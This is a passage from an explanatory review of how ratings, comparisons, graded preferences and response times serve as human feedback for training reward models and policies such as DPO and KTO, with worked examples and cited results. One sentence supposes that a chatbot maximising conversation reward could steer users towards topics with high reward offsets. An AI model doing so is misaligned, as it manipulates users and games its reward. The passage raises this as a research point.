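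Standardising doesn't correct for a rater who scores good work as others do but scores bad work much lower, and it can do harm when each person has given only a few ratings. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* quotes John Langford, who helped run a large machine learning conference in 2012. His team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Keeping only the order of each person's scores may look like the safe response, but *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* proves that it discards useful information, however much raters' scales differ. Suppose that paper A is better than paper B, and that two reviewers would score them as follows:

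| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Strict reviewer | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each reviewer gets one paper at random. If the lenient reviewer gets A, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, so A correctly leads by 0.8. If the strict reviewer gets A, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.7, so B wrongly leads by 0.3. Choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than chance.

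But the gap is larger when A, the better paper, gets the higher score. This is true whatever the two scales, because A's higher quality adds to the gap in that case and reduces it in the other. We can use this by choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that increases with the gap. With one of the rules in the paper, we would choose it 72% of the time when the gap is 0.8 and 62% when it is 0.3. The higher-scored paper is the better one only when the gap is 0.8, so we would be right 72% of the time in that case and 38% in the other, or 55% on average. Rankings can't help here because neither reviewer has seen both papers.

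The advantage is small, and the main proof assumes that each reviewer always gives better papers higher scores. The researchers expect this of careful reviewers, but not of crowd workers who spend a few seconds on each answer. For such quick work, they accept that scores may contradict people's own rankings and that rankings are often easier to provide.

### Tests with the same raters

Kreutzer's and Shah's studies used separate groups for the two formats. In more recent studies, the same people used both, which removes differences between the groups.

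Organisers of the main annual machine translation evaluation used a 5-point scale in 2006 and switched to rankings in 2007. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) reports a 2007 finding that annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert scores than when they ranked translations. The organisers moved to scores from 0 to 100 in 2016, and in 2021 to a method in which professionals mark each error and its severity, and a program computes a score from these marks.

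Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared this last method with two others. The same three professional translators judged each translation in all three formats. To put the formats on an equal footing, the researchers reduced every result to which of two translations was better, or a tie, before computing alpha:

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
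|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Saying which of two translations is better | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Just choosing the better translation improved agreement very little. The largest gain came when translators saw both versions but still marked the errors in each. They then treated the same error alike in both translations much more often. For Chinese, they marked 68% of shared errors at the same place in both, compared with 27% when they saw one translation at a time. Some of the consistency that people attribute to comparisons may therefore come from seeing the outputs together, which raters can also do while scoring each one separately.

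Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in agreement were not significant. The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024, so practice may also have contributed to the gains. But choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors.

The art experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues also used both formats. They rated 150 paintings on five qualities, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs in each category. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons on the same pairs, much as Shah's team did. Alpha was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.309 for converted ratings. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, than for colour.

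This is the clearest evidence that the same people agree more when they compare, though they were judging paintings, not AI outputs. The experts had already seen every painting by the time they compared them. A 5-point scale also forces ties between paintings that an expert could tell apart, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

The comparisons also took more expert time, 108 hours against 7 for the ratings. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. For the same money, it may be better to ask more people for ratings than fewer people for comparisons.

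### Agreement on single outputs and on averages

Ratings can be useful even when agreement between raters is low. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ratings of how coherent summaries were had an alpha of only 0.22. But when the researchers split the judgements into two halves with different raters and different documents, the summarising systems' average scores were almost the same in both (reliability 0.96). Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence, but not for repetition. A reward model can also average out errors, but only across outputs it has learned to treat as similar.

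Comparisons of AI answers can also be quite inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", but only 59% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and nobody rated the same answers one at a time, so the study can't show whether ratings would have been more stable. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

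Developers can collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) simulated spending a fixed budget on ratings, comparisons or both. A mixture worked best when getting the top outputs right mattered most. Ratings could then cover the whole collection cheaply, and comparisons could focus on the best outputs, where many ratings are already at the top of the scale.

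## What comparisons leave out, and how it can be put back

Even if every judge were perfectly consistent, comparisons wouldn't show how good an answer is in absolute terms, or how much it matters that one answer is better than another. The first omission is mostly harmless in training, but the second can lead developers to the wrong model.

### The level of the rewards

Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, the amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. If we add b(x) to the reward R(x, y) of every answer y to prompt x, the gap between two answers stays the same:

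[R(x, A) + b(x)] − [R(x, B) + b(x)] = R(x, A) − R(x, B)

We could add 50 to the reward of every answer about cooking and subtract 50 from every answer about law, and no number of comparisons would show which version was right.

This doesn't affect what the policy should do with a given prompt. In InstructGPT's last stage, training maximised the reward minus a KL penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the earlier model, π_ref. The best policy for this kind of objective has a known formula, which Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state as

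π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(b(x)/β), so the factor cancels. For example, suppose π_ref gives two answers equal probability and β is 1. The best policy then chooses the better answer 73% of the time, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or −9 and −10.

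The level does matter when every answer is bad. Developers may want a system to refuse a question, or pass it to a person, if its best answer isn't good enough. With ratings, they could set a cut-off, such as 3 out of 7. Fageot and colleagues list threshold decisions among the uses that suit ratings. A cut-off on a reward learned from comparisons has no fixed meaning, because the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Raters can solve this by also comparing the answers with a refusal, which places the refusal on the same scale.

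The level also matters if a system can influence which prompts it receives. A chatbot trained to maximise its total reward over a conversation could learn to steer users towards topics where b(x) happens to be high.

The level does not matter for trading one prompt against another, for instance when a model can improve its cooking advice only by getting worse at law. If two models answer the same prompts, adding b(x) changes both totals by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two rewards rank all possible models identically exactly when one is a positive constant times the other, plus some b(x), with the same constant for every prompt. Trading between prompts therefore requires a common unit, so that a gain of 1 on a cooking question is worth as much as a gain of 1 on a legal question.

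### A trivial fault and a grave one

Comparisons can fail to provide this common unit. Suppose that a chatbot makes two mistakes. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, it fails to mention a dangerous interaction. When someone asks for a birthday invitation, it misspells a word. The developers have two candidate updates, one that fixes only the medical answer and one that fixes only the spelling. Ten people compare the old and corrected answers to each prompt, and also rate them from 1 to 7:

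| | Medicine question | Invitation |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the corrected answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average rating of the old answer | 1 | 6 |
| Average rating of the corrected answer | 7 | 7 |

The comparisons look the same for both prompts, so they give no reason to choose one update over the other. The ratings show a gain of 6 for the medical correction and 1 for the spelling correction.

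The Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer one option from how much they disagree, which works if people are more divided when the difference matters less. When everyone agrees, the comparisons show only which option is preferred. The size of the reward gap then depends on the network and the training settings, not on how much harm a mistake could do.

The inferred strengths can even be in the wrong order, because disagreement measures how easily people notice a difference, and a serious fault can be hard to notice. If one of the ten people overlooks the missing warning, the best-fitting gap for the medical correction is ln 9, or about 2.2, while the gap for the spelling correction keeps growing.

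Most datasets don't measure disagreement directly either. Whitfill and Slocum point out that datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so there is no share of votes to convert into a reward gap. The reward model has to estimate the gap from other pairs that it treats as similar.

### The impossibility argument

Whitfill and Slocum turn this kind of example into a proof. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompts matter most. One model is better on the medicine question and another is better on the invitation, so the developers prefer different models overall. Because they agree on every comparison between answers to the same prompt, their datasets are identical, however large. An algorithm that uses only comparisons must select the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them.

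The argument applies to any method that uses only comparisons, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy itself to the comparisons instead of training a separate reward model. But it assumes that judges' answers contain no random variation, and it shows only that any given algorithm will fail on some preferences. It doesn't show how often such failures occur or how serious they are.

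Whitfill and Slocum tested whether training involves such trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out examples while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had improved the fit on some prompts and worsened it on others, without any information about which prompts were more important.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

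Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Economists have long used such willingness-to-pay questions to measure how much people value things.

If w is the amount for a pair, the reward model learns by minimising

[R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) − w]²

where y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse one. If a labeller would pay $50 for the medical correction and $1 for the spelling, the reward gaps should be 50 and 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data to cover every prompt and answer, this method always finds the preferred model. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that every dollar is worth the same to the labeller.

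Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements of chatbot answers. The labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, didn't pay anything. For part of the data, they expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of a sum of money. They reported that giving an amount made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer. One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. A slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

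Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of the amounts is more peaked than the model's logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the curve describes how judgements of the same pair vary, not how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

The researchers' most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then trained a mixture of the two models on judgements of the individual answers and checked which model received more weight. Training on strength of preference favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO, which uses only comparisons. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, but in those, training on strength of preference led to an acceptable choice 91.7% of the time, compared with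 33.3% for DPO. Ties counted as correct for both methods.

Another experiment used a reward model instead of people to label the answers. A policy trained on the exact difference in reward between answers earned 50% more reward than one trained only on which answer had won, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. The labels contained no human error, so the result shows how much knowing the strength of a preference could help if people could report it perfectly.

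The researchers then trained language models on the human data and tested them on new pairs:

| Test | DPO on comparisons | DPO on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

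As the theory predicts, training on amounts helps with important differences and does worse on style. But both models ranked new pairs only slightly better than chance, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, training on amounts led 65% to 50% on the unweighted test, but with a stronger one, both methods scored 34%. These results are too unstable to show how much real willingness-to-pay data improves a model.

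### One strategy for many prompts

A model that can't give every prompt its own ideal treatment has to make trade-offs. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a language model as a set of strategies learned in its original training, such as answering directly or checking each step. Later training changes which strategy the model uses for which kinds of prompt.

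Suppose that a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones in advance, so it has to use one strategy for ten questions. The values of its answers are as follows:

| Strategy | Each of 8 easy questions | Each of 2 hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |

Answering directly wins eight of the ten comparisons, because checking every step makes the easy answers needlessly long, but checking has the higher total score. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which each question is a voter. Checking every step is like a compromise candidate who is never a bad choice but seldom anyone's first, and it loses because votes don't show how strongly each voter feels.

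They prove that this problem can arise for any original model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons. There is always some objective for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is true even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of the model's latest outputs. Like Whitfill and Slocum's proof, this one concerns the worst case, and the gap may be much smaller on ordinary tasks.

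One reply is that real judges make errors, and that how often they err indicates how much better one answer is than another. Earlier proofs that RLHF can find the best policy depend on this, and assume that the reward gap between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. Zhao and colleagues answer that developers generally can't verify this relationship, and that the result can fail if the relationship is different. Suppose an answer's chance of winning is proportional to its value. Answers worth 0.9 and 0.3 then split the votes 75 to 25, but so do answers worth 0.009 and 0.003. The votes reveal the ratio of the two values but not the size of the difference between them. With errors of this kind, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

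They also tested whether judges penalise a careful strategy. For each of 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, a judge compared two correct answers, one in which the model reconsidered its earlier steps and one in which it didn't. The judge usually preferred the answer without backtracking. But the judge was Gemini 2.0 Pro, not a person, and it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers. The researchers didn't train a model on these preferences, so the test supports one step of the argument but doesn't show that training would make a model reason worse.

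A few numerical judgements could largely fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that the loss can be limited to a constant factor with a number of such judgements that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could, for example, flag especially poor answers or say how large some of their preferences are. Flagging the two direct answers worth 0 would show that answering directly is risky. Raters could instead declare a tie unless one answer is much better. The eight small differences would then become ties, and checking every step would win by two to nil. This works only for tasks where small differences don't matter.

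### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model without knowing whether it describes their data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what happens when it doesn't. They show that the usual training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between people's true preference probabilities and those the reward model predicts, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's choices, and what counts as closest depends on which pairs the developers collected.

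For example, suppose preferences are circular, and 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Equal rewards are the best fit only if all three pairs are equally common in the data. If A and B appear together ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the model predicts that 67% will prefer A to B, which is nearly right. But it predicts that only 41% will prefer B to C, so it gets the majority's choice wrong.

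Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the gaps between rewards may not measure the strength of preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. Developers can create this situation by taking good answers from one generator and bad answers from another. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the good source and its probability in the bad one. An answer that is eight times as common in the good source as in the bad one gets a reward of ln 8, or about 2.1, whether it is better because of correct spelling or sound medical advice.

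### Asking how much better

A simple way to recover the strength of a preference is to collect graded comparisons, in which raters also say whether an answer is slightly or much better. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, but merged the top two for training and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues propose turning each grade into a probability. Raters would learn that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, and the reward model would train towards 75% instead of 100%. For that pair alone, the best reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the grades are right on average, they lead to the same rewards as ordinary comparisons when data is unlimited, and to rewards with less random variation when it is limited.

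To test this, the researchers simulated the grades with an existing reward model. Small reward models trained on them did better on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
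| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle grade for answers of similar quality. Accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset hardly changed. Because no person supplied a grade, the experiment doesn't show whether people can estimate these percentages. The method also measures expected agreement, not importance. Everyone would prefer both the medical correction and the spelling correction, so both should get the top grade.

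Grades can reflect importance if raters use them that way, but developers then need to know how much larger the reward gap should be for "much better" than for "slightly better". Some have chosen the numbers by hand, as Meta did for Llama 2 when it tried requiring the gap to exceed a margin that ranged from 0 for the weakest grade to 3 for the strongest. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

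Their model places the reward gap s between two answers on a line and divides the line into one segment per grade. The boundaries, or thresholds, are ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on. The probability of a grade whose segment runs from ζ_a to ζ_b is

σ(ζ_b − s) − σ(ζ_a − s)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose there are seven grades, with thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the reward gap is 2, the model gives the strongest grade in favour of the answer a probability of 27%, the next grade 35% and the weakest favourable grade 20%. If raters keep choosing the strongest grade for similar pairs, training widens the gap or lowers the top threshold. It adjusts the thresholds and the rewards simultaneously, with a penalty on large thresholds because otherwise both could keep growing forever.

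Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with human grades from −3 to +3. Evaluating each combination of model and dataset on two benchmarks gave 12 tests. Their best version of ordinal regression, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest average score in seven. Rules with hand-picked numbers scored highest in four, and another version of ordinal regression scored highest in one.

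In one setting, ordinal regression made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The average reward gap on those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5, though part of this drop may reflect smaller rewards overall, since the penalty on thresholds also limits the scale of the rewards. On 448 new pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time.

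When the researchers shifted every grade in the training data by one level, the RewardBench scores barely changed. This suggests that the method tolerates careless grading, but also that the exact grades contributed little to these scores. Both benchmarks test whether the better answer gets the higher reward, so they don't measure whether a reward model has learned which differences matter most. A fixed set of grades also limits how large a difference graders can record, so a dangerous medical error and an unhelpful answer may both get the strongest grade.

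### Response time and agreement

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so developers might be able to infer its strength from response times without asking raters anything more. But some raters are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses response times only to rank comparisons within a similar group, such as those made by the same rater. This helps avoid differences in speed, much as comparisons help avoid differences in how leniently raters score.

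Suppose one rater makes three comparisons in 2, 4 and 9 seconds. The method trains the reward model to give the 2-second comparison the largest reward gap and the 9-second comparison the smallest. It also adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking. This pushes all three real gaps above zero, so that the preferred answers get higher rewards.

The method calculates the loss by treating the ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the probability that a comparison comes next is its e^gap divided by (1 + the sum of e^gap for all remaining comparisons). If the reward model's current gaps for three comparisons, listed in the correct order, are 1.5, 1 and 0.2, that order has a probability of 48% × 55% × 55%, or about 14%, and training adjusts the model to raise this probability. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry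 loss.

In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. But response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset of judgements from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the workers also had to grade and explain their choices, which affected the time they took. Using the workers' grades of "slight" or "clear" preference raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

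The best signal was agreement among the four workers who judged each pair. Using it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it requires several judgements of every pair, and it has the same weakness as inferring the strength of a preference from disagreement. Four people may all notice a spelling mistake while one of them misses a dangerous omission. Response time could mislead in the same way, because people may take longer to notice the omission.

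### Ratings and comparisons together

Collecting some ratings as well as comparisons can restore the missing level. The model by Fageot and colleagues treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose reward, θ₀, is the boundary between good and bad. For a thumbs up or thumbs down, this amounts to

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y) − θ₀))

The program learns θ₀ along with the rewards. Adding b(x) to every answer to a prompt would now change the predicted share of thumbs up, so ratings can determine the level as long as raters use the same boundary for every prompt. If all the answers to a prompt fall below θ₀, that is a reason for the system to refuse. Ratings can also help show how strong a preference is. In the example of the two mistakes, raters might all give the old medical answer a thumbs down and the corrected one a thumbs up, but give both invitations a thumbs up.

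Ratings can also place items roughly before comparisons separate the close ones. This mixture worked best in simulations by Fageot and colleagues when the top items mattered most. In one test with 100 items, each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. At the largest budget, the correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and more than 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But the benefit depended on using the ratings to choose which items to compare. When the researchers chose pairs at random and gave all items equal weight, mixing the formats did not help.

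In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) use a program to find the best few items in a pool, such as job applicants or language models. The program chooses the human judgements one at a time. Before each choice, it estimates how much every possible rating or comparison would reduce the expected loss from selecting the wrong items, and divides this by the price of the judgement.

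An early version of the program collected too many ratings. Ratings help to estimate the average quality of the pool, which makes the estimate for every item more certain. But this doesn't help to choose among the items, just as adding b(x) to every reward doesn't change the best policy. Goldberger and Rudi therefore corrected the program to ignore this information.

In their simulations, ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. The program spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on promising items. In the second half, it gradually switched to comparing items near the cut-off. With ratings alone, the shortfall from the best possible selection was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with both. When a comparison cost as much as two ratings, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. When the price rose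 to three ratings, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both.

Neither team trained a reward model for text, and both simulated the judges. Their models assume that ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying quality, though Goldberger and Rudi cite earlier work in which this assumption fitted human data well once the two formats could have different amounts of error. Developers may benefit without an elaborate program. Goldberger and Rudi tried a fixed schedule that used the first half of the budget for ratings and the second for comparisons. It did worse than the flexible program in 22 of 24 settings, but never by more than 29%.

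## Which format trains the better system?

The most direct way to compare the formats is to train one system on ratings and another on comparisons, then see which works better. OpenAI never trained a version of InstructGPT on its contractors' ratings, but other teams have since run such tests on language models and simulated robots.

### What a fair test needs

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for such a test. Both reward models should learn from the same prompts and answers, or a better collection of answers could decide the result. People should also give both the ratings and the comparisons directly. Comparisons derived from ratings omit any preference between two answers with the same grade, and they worked poorly in the paper's early experiments. Finally, the labels must be good enough for a difference to show. A large model trained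 on any of three older datasets scored no more than 60% on a set of hard chat questions where guessing would give 50%. It scored over 80% when trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

A test of the two formats should meet two further conditions to be useful to developers who pay for labels. Both sets of labels should cost the same in total, since a comparison often takes longer than a rating. The final evaluation should also favour neither format. If people judge the finished systems by comparing their answers, a system trained to win comparisons may have an advantage that would disappear if people judged one answer at a time.

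### The same answers, rated and compared

Wang's team at NVIDIA met the three conditions they had set. Three to five annotators read each prompt with two answers, graded each answer for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers. The researchers averaged the three closest judgements of each pair. They dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

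The two kinds of label mostly agreed. The strength of preference correlated with the difference in helpfulness grades at 0.90. But when two answers had the same grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons added information.

The researchers trained a regression reward model on the helpfulness grades and several Bradley–Terry models on the comparisons, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One Bradley–Terry version used only the direction of each preference. Another required a larger reward gap for a stronger preference, as Meta had tried for Llama 2. A third, called Scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplied the usual loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

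L = −m · ln σ(R_θ(x, y_w) − R_θ(x, y_l))

A "much better" pair therefore counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

The regression model scored 93.0% on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry models scored as follows, depending on whether they started from the original Llama model or from the finished regression model:

| Bradley–Terry version | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
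|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Required gap | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression beat the best model trained only on comparisons by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 test pairs, which gives a score near 93% a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Using the strength of preference in the right way made a larger difference of 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format "does not matter too much" if training uses all the information in the labels.

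Using both formats worked best, but only with the scaled loss. The other two versions did no better than the regression model they started from. The researchers then took the change in the regression model's weights from training on comparisons and made it about 1.5 times as large. This raised the score from 93.7% to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. They tried more than two dozen multipliers, so luck may explain part of the 0.4-point gain.

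The annotators saw both answers before grading either, which probably made their grades more consistent. In the translation study by Song and colleagues, much of the gain in agreement came from seeing two outputs together. So the result shows that ratings work about as well as comparisons when people give both in one sitting. Ratings collected for one answer at a time might do worse, though they would also cost less.

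RewardBench scores have since become less informative. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), ArmoRM, trained on absolute ratings, and Skywork-Reward, trained on 80,000 pairs, each ranked first when released, and a later model scored 95.0%. Skywork's developers had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

Both kinds of model have scored lower on harder tests. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle differences in content rather than differences in style. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression model, scored 92.2% on RewardBench but 69.5% on RM-Bench. A Skywork model trained on pairs scored 92.5% and 70.1%. The two models differ greatly in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, but both showed a similarly large weakness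 on RM-Bench.

### How the evaluation format affects the result

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used both formats for training and for evaluation. They first checked whether people's ratings and comparisons agree. Thirteen crowdworkers rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared those answers in 500 pairs and could call the two equal.

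When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, the two formats gave the same result 41% of the time. In 45% of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 14% they gave opposite winners. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the formats disagreed 58% of the time.

Some of the roughly 60% disagreement between the formats is disagreement between people, because different people used each one. Among those who made comparisons, one person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side said "equal". Under the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time, so changing the format may have added little further disagreement.

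Some of the difference seemed to come from how people approached each task. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the denser answer marked it down because they thought it didn't follow the instructions.

For training, the researchers used labels from GPT-3.5 because human labels cost too much. They bought 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600, and trained a reward model on each set. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers, here 64, and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. People judged the chosen answers against those of text-davinci-003 on 553 new instructions. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

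| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing them | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating each one | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when people compared answers. When they rated answers instead, it was 0.7 points behind, a difference too small to be meaningful with 553 instructions. The results are stronger evidence that its advantage disappeared than that it reversed. Its training data was also more expensive.

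This is a problem for claims that depend only on win rates, because a win rate summarizes comparisons. If people prefer a new model's answers 60% of the time, users who see a single answer still may not be more satisfied. The problem is smaller when the systems differ greatly in quality. InstructGPT, for example, beat GPT-3 in comparisons and also received higher average ratings. But a test of two label formats usually produces a small difference, so which system scores better can depend on the evaluation format.

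The same caution applies to evaluations that favour numerical labels. Whitfill and Slocum also tested how well their models' reward gaps matched the amounts people said they would pay on new pairs. The model trained on such amounts had 56% lower squared error than the model trained on plain comparisons, but only the first had learned to predict amounts. The two models were almost equally good at choosing the preferred answer.

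### DPO: comparisons without a reward model

Researchers can also train the policy on people's labels directly. For comparisons, the best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the formula, given earlier, for π*, the policy that best balances reward against staying close to the original model. Solving that formula for the reward gives

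R(x, y) = β · ln [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x)

We can't use this directly to compute a reward, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the gap into the usual loss gives

L = −ln σ(β · ln [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · ln [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

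The loss now depends only on the policy and the original model. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes it than the original model did. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made the preferred answer four times as probable and the other answer half as probable, the reward gap is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. The predicted chance that people choose the preferred answer is then 55%, and the loss is 0.59.

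Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, and the change is larger when the implied rewards rank the two answers in the wrong order. The policy also doesn't need to generate new answers during training.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and did as well or better at summaries and short dialogues. NVIDIA's later results with a much larger model went the other way. Wang and colleagues trained it with DPO on their comparisons, and with two reinforcement learning algorithms on rewards from their combined reward model. They used the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which GPT-4 compares answers:

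| Training method | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 55.7 |
| DPO, best version | 52.9 |
| PPO | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 |

With the same reward model, REINFORCE scored 26 points higher than PPO, a more complex algorithm. In this version of REINFORCE, the policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and training compared each answer's reward with the average of the other three. A difference in algorithms could easily hide the effect of the labels, so any test of ratings against comparisons must use the same algorithm for both.

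### KTO: learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also trains the policy directly, but each example is a single answer marked good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses usually matter more to them than gains of the same size.

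In KTO, the value of an answer is r = ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and the reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own answers. The loss is

- for a good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- for a bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

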